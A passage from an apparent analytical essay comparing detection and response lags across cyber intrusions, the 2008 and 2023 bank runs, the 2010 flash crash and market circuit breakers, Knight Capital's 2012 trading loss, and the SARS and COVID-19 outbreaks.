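| Outsiders told the victim | 43% | 34% |
| Attacker told the victim | 14% | 14% |

The median time to detect an intrusion was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, and has fallen by about 90% in ten years. ZeroHunt, quoting Help Net Security, puts the 2025 median at about nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when someone outside told them.

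Much of the long fall in the median may have come from a change in the attackers. Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025 the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. More extortion therefore lowers the median even if defenders are no better at finding intruders. The opposite seems to have happened in 2025, when espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed. Mandiant attributes the longer median mainly to espionage and to North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The median was 122 days in both kinds of case.

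Even a short dwell time can be too long, because some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over their access to another group, which may steal data or demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 2022, a company that reacted to a minor alert the same day had a fair chance of acting before the handover.

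The true median is probably longer than 14 days, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody has found. Suppose investigators find 60 of 100 intrusions, half of those within 14 days, and the other 40 last longer than any of the 60. The median for all 100 is then longer than the dwell time in 50 of the 60 known cases. If investigators find fewer than half of the intrusions, and the rest again last longer, the true median is longer than any dwell time they have recorded.

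There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies tend to call in Mandiant for serious cases and deal with minor ones themselves, often quickly. This could make the median too high for ordinary crime, but probably not for espionage, where intruders try hardest to stay hidden.

Investigators may also underestimate dwell time in the cases they find. Many organisations delete their network records after 90 days. Attackers often install the Brickstorm backdoor on network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor, and intrusions using it lasted an average of 393 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that a victim with only 90 days of records cannot see how such an intrusion began. If investigators then take the oldest surviving trace as the start, the dwell time they record is too short by most of a year.

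## Bank runs in 2008 and 2023

A bank run soon becomes obvious because the money leaves within days or hours. In August 2007 central banks noticed trouble in the credit markets at once and lent heavily the same day, but they took about a year to accept that the whole financial system was in danger. In March 2023 US authorities guaranteed every deposit at two failed banks four days after the first announced a loss.

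### How a run works

Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but a bank puts most of the money into loans and securities that pay off over years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100. Its assets are worth $105 if it keeps them, but it gets only 80% of their value if it has to sell in a hurry. To pay out *w* dollars it must therefore sell assets worth 1.25*w*. What remains still covers the other deposits if

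105 − 1.25*w* ≥ 100 − *w*

so *w* can be at most 20. If depositors take out $10, the rest will get their money in full. If they take out $30, those who wait will lose, although the bank was sound that morning. Withdrawing is sensible for each depositor if enough others withdraw, and so a widespread fear of a run can cause one.

The fear spreads to similar banks with good reason, because one bank's forced sales lower the value of the assets the others hold. If those sales push prices down to 70% of full value, a second bank with the same assets can survive withdrawals of only about $12. Deposit insurance removes the motive to run only up to a limit, which was $250,000 per depositor in the United States in 2023.

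Economists used to treat runs either as pure panics or as reactions to weak banks. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) points to later models that allow for both. In the example, a smaller scare would bring down a bank with a cushion of less than $5.

### Thirteen months from the first freeze to Lehman

On 9 August 2007 a unit of the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer put a price on some of their American mortgage securities. It blamed "the complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of that market, according to National Mortgage News' *French Bank Suspends Fund NAVs*. The economics blog Money and Banking's *Looking Back* (2017) dates the crisis from that day, but also quotes a list of other candidates that begins with the peak of the US housing bubble in mid-2006. Counted from the freeze, the main events were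 these:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2007 | 0 | BNP Paribas freezes three funds |
| 12 December 2007 | 125 | Five central banks announce joint measures |
| 16 March 2008 | 220 | JPMorgan agrees to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns, with help from the Federal Reserve |
| 15 September 2008 | 403 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 3 October 2008 | 421 | The US rescue law takes effect |
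| 8 October 2008 | 426 | Six central banks cut interest rates together |
| 10 October 2008 | 428 | Finance ministers and central bankers of the G7, seven large rich economies, agree on a plan |
| 14–15 November 2008 | 463–464 | Leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies, hold their first summit |

The European Central Bank (ECB) lent banks €94.8 billion on the day of the freeze. The next morning, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) committee that sets US interest rates discussed the problem on a call, transcribed in the Fed's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007* (2007). Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, wanted to help markets set prices again and said it was "not a question of bailing anybody out". Timothy Geithner, who ran the Fed's New York branch, had no sign that the large, diversified banks were short of funds, but he warned that this could change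 quickly.

Bernanke also listed measures the Fed might take later, including a swap line, in which the Fed lends dollars to another central bank in exchange for that bank's currency. The other central bank can then lend those dollars to banks in its jurisdiction. The Fed opened a swap line with the ECB 124 days later.

By December the Fed's staff understood more. In the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007), Fed official Brian Madigan said the trouble was "not simply a shortage of liquidity". Banks were losing money on their loans, and none of the proposed lending schemes could fix that. He also warned that launching several measures at once might make people think the Fed was more worried than it was. This problem is peculiar to runs, since visible alarm among defenders does not make a threat such as a computer worm spread faster.

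Five days later Bernanke told the committee that financial firms had written off about $75 billion, $45 billion of it in the six weeks since its last meeting. He still did not expect any major institution to come near insolvency, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript (2007). On 12 December five central banks announced their joint measures, including the swap line (European Central Bank, *Measures designed to address elevated pressures in short-term funding markets*, 2007). This first joint action came after four months and dealt with a shortage of cash, but the central banks had not yet accepted that big banks might fail.

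Bear Stearns relied on repo loans, which are very short-term loans secured on bonds and other securities. In March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, called the run "eye-opening" for regulators, who had thought such loans safe because they were secured. The commission titled its chapter on the next five months "Systemic Risk Concerns".

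The transcripts from September make it hard to date recognition to the spring of 2008, seven months after the freeze. On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the committee left its interest rate at 2%. Some officials feared that a cut would be an over-reaction, according to The Irish Times' *Records show Fed on edge during darkest days of 2008 crisis*. "I think that our policy is looking actually pretty good," Bernanke said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014). The Fed's chief forecaster expected growth to pick up gradually over the coming year. Instead, the economy shrank at an annual rate of 8.3% in the last quarter of 2008, according to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014).

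Three weeks later, on 7 October, Bernanke told his colleagues that nearly all markets had stopped working or were under extreme stress, Treasury & Risk reports. He now wanted to cut the rate, and admitted that "this comes as a surprise to me", a remark highlighted in Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable*.

The recognition lag was about 14 months on the strictest reading and seven on the most generous. Thirteen is a fair middle figure, since Lehman's failure forced officials to change their view, even if they needed a few weeks to absorb it. All three figures start from the freeze, when the bad loans were already years old. The Commission found that people had ignored warning signs before the crisis, according to Crane Data, a firm that follows money market funds.

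### Three weeks from Lehman to a joint cut

Officials moved much faster once they feared for the whole system. At the meeting on 16 September, Bernanke obtained authority for unlimited currency swaps. By the end of the month, the Fed had agreed to raise its swap lines with nine central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008) notes that three of the officials briefing the committee that morning had worked all night.

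They had also spent the weekend on Wachovia, a large bank that had been losing about $1 billion of deposits a day. US law normally obliges the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failing bank in the way that costs its fund least. The systemic risk exception lets it do more if the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury agree that the wider system is in danger. On Friday 26 September Wachovia's managers decided that they could not get through another week. By late Sunday afternoon the three agencies had agreed, the Treasury secretary had consulted the president, and the government had used the exception for the first time. (Wells Fargo later bought Wachovia without the FDIC's help.)

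Congress took longer. The officials on Monday's call assumed that the Treasury's $700 billion rescue bill would pass within days, but the House of Representatives voted it down that afternoon. Share prices plunged, and a revised bill became law on Friday 3 October, about two weeks after the Treasury sent Congress its first draft.

Central banks jointly cut interest rates on 8 October 2008, 23 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Canada, the euro area, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, and the Bank of Japan declared its support, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008). Lanman (2008) contrasts this with September 2001, when the Fed cut first after the terrorist attacks and other central banks followed. On 10 October 2008, the G7 promised to use every available tool to keep important institutions from failing. The G20 leaders met two months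 after Lehman's bankruptcy, after the worst of the panic had passed.

The central banks' coordination lag was 23 days if recognition dates from Lehman's collapse. Arranging the rate cut must have taken more than the single day that followed Bernanke's change of mind on 7 October, so that date is too late a starting point. The central banks were already working together while they were still finding out how bad things were. They said they had been in "continuous close consultation" throughout the crisis, but this apparently did not help them see the danger sooner.

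It is harder to say when the panic was contained. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, the premium that banks charged for lending to one another peaked in the autumn of 2008. This timing suggests that the joint measures stopped the panic within weeks. They did not stop the recession, and in December the Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero.

People also reacted to the rescue, which started a new run within days. In mid-September investors ran on money market funds, which many people and companies use like bank accounts, and the Treasury promised to insure the funds. Banks then complained that customers were moving their deposits into the newly insured funds. By 29 September the Treasury had limited its promise to money already in the funds on a fixed date.

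### March 2023: $42 billion in a day

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

| Date in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, evening | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
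| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10, morning | Customers are waiting to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators close the bank |
| Sunday 12, evening | Regulators close Signature Bank, and the government guarantees all deposits at both banks |
| Monday 13 | Depositors run on 19 banks |
| Wednesday 15 | Credit Suisse's share price collapses, and the Swiss central bank offers it a loan |
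| Sunday 19 | UBS agrees to take over Credit Suisse |

If customers made most of Thursday's withdrawals from SVB within ten hours, they took out more than $4 billion an hour. Wachovia, a much larger bank, lost about a quarter of that hourly amount in an average day of its 2008 run. Thursday's and Friday's withdrawal requests together came to more than four-fifths of SVB's deposits.

Cipriani and colleagues used confidential records of transfers between banks to trace how the run spread. They studied 663 banks that made at least 30 such payments a day, and counted a run when a bank's net outflow exceeded its usual level by five standard deviations, far more than ordinary variation could explain. By that test, 22 banks suffered a run between 9 and 14 March, and some lost 10% of their assets in a day. On Friday 10 March, the outflows came mostly after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed,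 and the announcement itself acted as a signal to run.

Sunday's guarantee did not end the runs either. Most of the 22 banks suffered their runs on Monday, and the money left throughout the day, so the withdrawals were not just orders placed over the weekend. Large depositors at these banks had good reason to withdraw, because the guarantee covered only SVB and Signature and they could not be sure of the same treatment. The guarantee may still have prevented something worse. Ordinary households hardly ran at all, and Cipriani and colleagues cannot rule out that they would have done so without it.

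SVB's run was fast mainly because the bank had a small number of very large depositors, many of whom knew one another and could act on the same news. Many people blamed social media and banking apps for the speed. These probably helped the news to travel, and researchers found that banks discussed more on Twitter saw larger falls in their share prices. But electronic transfers had already allowed a fast run on the bank Continental Illinois in 1984. Runs can also be much slower. Transfer records show that three Italian banks that had runs between 2012 and 2019 lost on average 3% of their deposits over about four weeks.

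The surviving banks borrowed to get through the run, and by the end of June the average one had won back its lost deposits by paying higher interest. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May, 50 days after the guarantee, so containment took far longer than the weekend of the guarantee. In the June 2026 revision of their study, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system altogether, and that survivors eventually replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones. That change should make those banks less vulnerable to another run.

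### Sixteen months of warnings

The guarantee came four days after SVB's announcement, but sixteen months after supervisors first found something wrong. In November 2021, they told SVB that it had not prepared properly for a sudden loss of funding. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required it to improve its risk management, but had not finished.

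The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision on 28 April. Michael Barr, its head of supervision, found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and had done too little about the problems they found. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, he partly blamed looser rules from 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision. Zahn (2023) reports that the Fed had also failed to foresee that the collapse of a bank like SVB could threaten others. The review stops at 8 March and does not assess the rescue.

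SVB's supervisors therefore had a short detection lag and a very long recognition lag, much as central banks did in 2007. In both cases, people with the right information wrote it down and discussed it, but kept treating the problem as routine until depositors or lenders ran.

### Why the 2023 rescue was faster

In September 2008 officials were improvising. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke complained that the Fed had no criteria for rescues, no public money to back it and no clear instructions from Congress. He called himself "decidedly confused and very muddled" about when to step in, according to American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*.

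In 2023 the authorities could rely more on existing tools. For SVB and Signature they used the systemic risk exception, which the government had first tried on Wachovia. The Fed opened a new lending programme for banks the same evening. Its swap lines with five major central banks had been permanent for almost ten years, so on 19 March the six central banks could agree to offer dollars daily instead of weekly without negotiating new lines. The Swiss government did have to issue an emergency decree so that UBS could buy Credit Suisse without a shareholder vote, but it didn't have to wait for parliament.

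The shock was also smaller and easier to understand. SVB's bonds were mostly safe ones with a known market price, so anybody could work out the loss. In August 2007, as Bernanke told his colleagues, nobody knew what the mortgage securities were worth, so nobody could tell which banks were in trouble.

Wachovia's rescue helps to separate the two explanations. Although the crisis was far larger than in 2023, the agencies agreed on the rescue within a weekend, as they did for SVB, because they already had the power to act. In the same weeks, the government needed a new law before it could put capital into banks, and passing it took about two weeks. This suggests that standing powers shorten the coordination lag even when the shock is huge. They do much less to shorten the recognition lag, which seems to depend more on how easily officials can see the losses. However, the comparison rests on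 very few cases, and the officials who rescued Wachovia in late September 2008 already recognised the threat.

Personal contacts probably mattered too, but there is little evidence that they made the difference. Central bankers were already in constant touch in 2007.

### What rescues teach banks and depositors

The case against quick rescues is that people come to rely on them. A bank that expects help can take bigger risks, and its lenders have less reason to check what it does, a problem economists call moral hazard. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed raised it on the call of 10 August 2007, when he asked what the Fed would get in return for its lending. Geithner replied that attaching conditions would weaken the promise.

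It also shaped the decision on Lehman. Many members of the committee congratulated themselves on having the strength not to rescue it, according to Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, which describes their attitude as incomprehensible. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed was more careful, calling the decision a "calculated bet" that would look bad if investors ran on money market funds. Investors were already doing so, and the price of one fund, Reserve Primary, fell below the promised dollar a share that same day.

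The attempt to teach a lesson through Lehman went very badly, but the worry behind it was sound. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that institutions considered too big to fail had been one source of the crisis. Rescues can make such institutions bigger. When Fisher complained in September 2008 that the mergers were concentrating banking in fewer firms, Bernanke agreed, and said mergers were one of the few tools the Fed had. In 2023 large depositors fled mainly to the largest US banks, and Switzerland's two biggest banks merged.

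In 2008 Bernanke proposed settling the terms of a rescue before the next crisis, so that everyone would know who would get help and who would bear the losses. The 2023 rescue partly followed that proposal. SVB's shareholders lost their money and its senior managers lost their jobs, which should discourage other banks from copying it. Its large depositors lost nothing, even though the law had insured them only up to $250,000. The runs on 19 other banks the next day show that large depositors did not yet expect full protection at every bank. If they come to expect it, runs may become rarer, but banks like SVB will find it easier to attract their money.

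## The flash crash of 2010 and automatic trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and regained most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour. The officials who dealt with SVB had a weekend to agree on a rescue, but this fall ended too quickly for officials to meet. It ended just as a computer at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Halts like this, which trigger automatically at a preset threshold, are called circuit breakers.

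### The crash minute by minute

The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises share trading in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures. Their staffs' joint report is among the documents listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Together with records from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, it gives this sequence in New York time:

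| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41–14:44 | The E-mini falls by 3% |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | Fast traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grow by only about 200 |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price starts to rise |
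| 14:47:54 | Shares in the consultancy Accenture, worth about $40 that afternoon, trade at one cent |
| About 14:52 | The program finishes selling |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and many buyers had withdrawn before the big sell order arrived. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective by the securities industry's trade body, the value of standing orders to buy E-minis had dropped from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion. The program therefore had more to sell than these orders could absorb. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

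The selling program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon had more contracts than they wanted and began selling them to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a program with a 9% target sells 5,400 a minute instead of 1,800, even if no new investor has arrived to buy them.

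Trading in the E-mini paused after the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, according to testimony by CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010). IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. CME Group reports that the price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed.

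The stock exchanges had no common way to pause trading in a falling share. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some falling shares, but orders went to other exchanges, which had even fewer buyers. CME Group pointed out that shares such as Accenture's kept falling while the futures were recovering. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at absurd prices.

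### Five weeks to a rule, five months to an explanation

CME had set the trigger and length of the E-mini pause in advance, so the recognition and coordination lags were zero. The regulatory response after the crash took weeks, which was quick for regulators. They published a preliminary report after 12 days. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved the first new rule, which the exchanges had proposed. It required every US exchange to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but the crash had not triggered them.

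On 10 September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to about 1,000 stocks and some funds. The final joint report is dated 30 September, day 147, and the two agencies' chairs announced it in a statement on 1 October (SEC, 2010). The regulators had approved a remedy 112 days before the date of the report explaining the crash.

### Who or what caused it?

The joint report treats the big sell order as the start of the collapse. CME Group (2010) objected the next day that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The program executing it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. On CME's figures, it must have sold at least twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so its selling alone cannot explain the collapse.

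However, CME was defending its own market, and the day's total volume is a poor basis for judging the order's size. The program's order was enormous compared with the standing orders to buy. It could also have done its damage early, by loading the fast traders with contracts they then had to sell. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if the order started the fall and the shortage of buyers turned it into a collapse.

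In *The Flash Crash*, the CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash and behaved much as they had on previous days. Their habit of quickly reselling what they bought was harmless when other buyers were waiting, but it made the crash worse when there were none.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which is placing large orders to make other traders expect a price change, then cancelling them before anyone can accept. He had done this on the day of the crash, but the joint report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much he had contributed to the crash. After the charges, CME Group (2015)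 repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the joint report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

The pause did not depend on any of these explanations being right. Its timing suggests that it helped, because the price turned at that moment even though the program was still selling. But this was a single event, and buyers might have returned a few seconds later anyway.

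### Price bands

Under the June 2010 rule, a pause began only after somebody had traded at a bad price. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the commission approved Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that prevents such trades, on 31 May 2012. Exchanges began to use it in 2013.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. Trades must normally stay within 5% of that average, so no exchange may complete one below $38 or above $42. If sellers push the price down to $38 and buyers do not fill their orders within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and all the others must stop too. The band moves with the average price. At the start of the day, when prices vary more, its width doubles, so trades may range from $36 to $44.

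This system would prevent a trade in Accenture at one cent. A share can still lose most of its value if the news is bad enough, but only in steps, each of which gives buyers time to respond.

### August 2015: too many halts and one too few

The first severe test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. About 80% of such products had no halt, but the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found one fund with 11 halts and 50 with more than four.

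The halts made it harder to work out what a fund was worth, and the wide opening bands let prices fall in bigger steps than they could later climb. If each step can move the price by up to one band width, a fund can fall from $40 to $28 in four steps of up to 10%, but needs eight steps of up to 5% to get back. With a five-minute halt between steps, the recovery takes over half an hour, even if every investor knows the fund is worth $40.

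Three large funds tracked the S&P 500 that morning. Trading in one was halted twice, and between the halts its spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, widened to more than 250 times the average. The other two funds' spreads were about six times their usual width. The halts may not have caused all of that difference, since disorderly prices also cause halts. But the funds held nearly the same shares, so the companies' prospects cannot explain the difference.

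The starting prices were part of the problem. If nobody traded a share or fund in the opening auction, the system centred its band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, and that midpoint could be far from a sensible price. Most halts occurred in such cases, according to an SEC document.

The circuit breaker for the whole market had the opposite problem and failed to trigger. It was meant to stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by SEC staff, reports that the largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%, but the published index fell by only 5.2%. The index fell less because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that the NYSE had not yet opened. The NYSE opens many shares late on volatile days, and five minutes after the opening it had opened only 38% of its companies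 in the index. The market began to recover within minutes without the breaker.

Fixes took much longer than in 2010. The exchanges changed how they set starting prices in July 2016, almost 11 months later. In January 2017 the SEC approved a second change, published in the Federal Register as *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). It required other exchanges to wait for the listing exchange to find a reopening price, unless the listing exchange had a technical fault. Before, they could resume trading after ten minutes without that price. The change needed the agreement of 13 exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body, which then had six more months to put it into effect.

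### China in 2016 and the pandemic in 2020

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. A 5% move in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that on 4 January 2016, the first day, trading stopped at about 13:13. Soon after it resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the whole sequence took less than half an hour, according to Kohlmann's *China's regulators change rules* (2016). That included the 15-minute halt, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade that day.

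The two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, traders knew that another small fall would end trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so at once, like depositors who expect their bank to close. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the magnet effect. In their model, prices swing more violently as the market approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Economists disagree about whether this happened in China. The Chinese regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. The regulator suspended the breaker the same evening, which was possible because it could act alone and because suspending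 a rule is much easier than repairing one.

The US thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last ends the day's trading. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% breaker stopped the market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, the first market-wide halts in the US since 1997. The index never reached the second threshold, and the market never closed early as China's had. But the index ended 16 March down 12% and went on falling for another week. A pause could help in 2010 because the shares were worth about as much as before, but in 2020 investors were reacting to a real disaster that a 15-minute halt could not change. Hui Chen, one of the economists who modelled the magnet effect, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during such a shock.

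### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Halting trading unnecessarily does harm, but so does having no halt. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, because of a software error. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it happened.

In the days before, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, which split large orders into small ones. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter it used to detect when an order was complete. The new software reused the signal that had switched on the old function, so on 1 August the eighth server began sending out small orders without stopping. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades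 in 154 stocks.

From 08:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails naming the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account but could not tell where they came from. While the system kept trading, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the faulty function on those servers too.

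The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the orders when Knight exceeded it. After 45 minutes Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the limit would have halted the orders within about a second. Knight had such a stop for some of its other trading. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to block orders beyond preset limits, and Knight's review had concluded that it complied. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million.

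Knight detected the problem almost as soon as the market opened, and it could disconnect its system without anyone else's agreement. It still took 45 minutes to do so, because its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect and tried to find the cause first.

### What a circuit breaker needs

The first requirement is a trigger that a machine can measure reliably and immediately. A price or the size of a position usually qualifies, but the stale index of August 2015 shows that even a simple number can be wrong when it is most needed. The trigger also has to measure the right thing. During Knight's losses, exchanges were watching the price of each share, but the clearest sign of trouble was the total amount Knight was buying and selling.

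A halt also requires everyone who could continue the activity to agree beforehand to stop. In 2010 sellers got around the NYSE's pause by trading elsewhere, much as simulated worms got past filters that only some networks had installed. Exchanges could agree on a common pause within five weeks because there were few of them, one regulator had power over them all, and the crash had just alarmed them. The agreement meant they didn't have to negotiate during the next fall in prices.

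Finally, false alarms must do little enough harm to be tolerable. A five-minute pause is little more than 1% of a trading day, and investors can usually wait. False alarms would do more harm on npm, so GitHub has a person check each detection first. For AI agents, the harm would depend on what they were doing when they stopped. Even in markets, where false alarms do little harm and records are excellent, choosing the threshold is difficult. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as "ill-understood and understudied", though exchanges have used them for decades.

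## SARS, COVID-19 and the record of outbreak detection

A stock exchange can halt trading on a price its computers read instantly. Health authorities usually start with a few patients who seem to have an ordinary illness, and the disease may cross a border before a laboratory has ruled out common causes. They took almost four months to raise a worldwide alarm over SARS in 2003 but still ended the outbreak. COVID-19 became a pandemic even though they declared an emergency in 2020, about five weeks after the first doctors' reports.

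### SARS: four months late and still in time

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia that spreads between people and is caused by a coronavirus first identified in 2003. The dates of its first known case and of China's report come from the World Health Organization (WHO) chronology *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | 0 | First known case, in Foshan in southern China |
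| 11 February 2003 | 87 | WHO receives reports from China's health ministry |
| 12 March | 116 | WHO issues its first global alert |
| 15 March | 119 | A second alert gives the disease its name |
| Mid-April | About 150 | A network of laboratories has identified the virus |
| 5 July | 231 | WHO declares the last chain of transmission broken |

The early cases were easy to miss because they appeared in small, scattered clusters during the influenza season, according to a chronology from the University of Massachusetts. But information stayed poor long after officials knew something was wrong. On 17 March 2003 China told WHO that the outbreak in Guangdong, the province around Foshan, was fading. Three days later the international count was 306 cases. On 26 March China reported that Guangdong alone had had 792 cases and 31 deaths by the end of February, according to EpiCentro's *Il punto sulla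 Sindrome Acuta Respiratoria Grave*, an Italian public health bulletin from the time.

WHO had identified only 55 cases of SARS when it issued the first alert, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2003). The alert helped doctors elsewhere to spot and isolate patients early. WHO also persuaded leading laboratories, which would normally have competed, to share samples and compare results every day. The laboratories identified the virus within a month, whereas scientists had needed years to identify HIV.

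SARS could still be contained after the delay because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill, often in their second week, and by then most were in hospital. In Hanoi 63% of the patients were health workers, and WHO's investigators could trace every case to one patient in one hospital. The concentration of cases in hospitals was terrible for the staff, but it meant that responders knew where to look.

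The share of infections that happen before symptoms can determine whether isolating patients stops an outbreak. Suppose each patient would infect three others on average without isolation, and hospitals isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. If 10% of infections happen before symptoms, each patient still infects 0.3 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If 40% happen before symptoms, each patient infects 1.2 others, and the outbreak keeps growing despite the isolation.

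SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Faster reporting would have saved many of those who died, but the disease could still be contained after the late start. Once the world was looking for SARS, ordinary isolation and contact tracing ended the outbreak in 115 days, about as long as it had taken to raise the alarm.

### COVID-19: a quick alarm that few governments heeded

The virus that causes COVID-19 also spreads from people who do not yet feel ill, so the same methods were far less likely to work. It was probably circulating in Wuhan, China, by November 2019. Doctors there raised the alarm in the last week of December.

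| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | 0 | A Wuhan doctor reports unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials |
| 31 December | 4 | WHO learns of the cluster |
| 11 January 2020 | 15 | Researchers publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | 24 | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | 27 | Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | 34 | WHO declares an international emergency |
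| 9 March | 73 | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | 75 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 23 March | 87 | The UK announces a lockdown |

The early steps were much quicker for COVID-19 than for SARS. WHO heard of the outbreak within days instead of months, and scientists had the genome, which laboratories need to design tests, about two weeks after the first report. Confirming that the virus spread between people took another nine days. Governments could have saved that time by assuming from the start that it did, as is prudent with a new respiratory virus.

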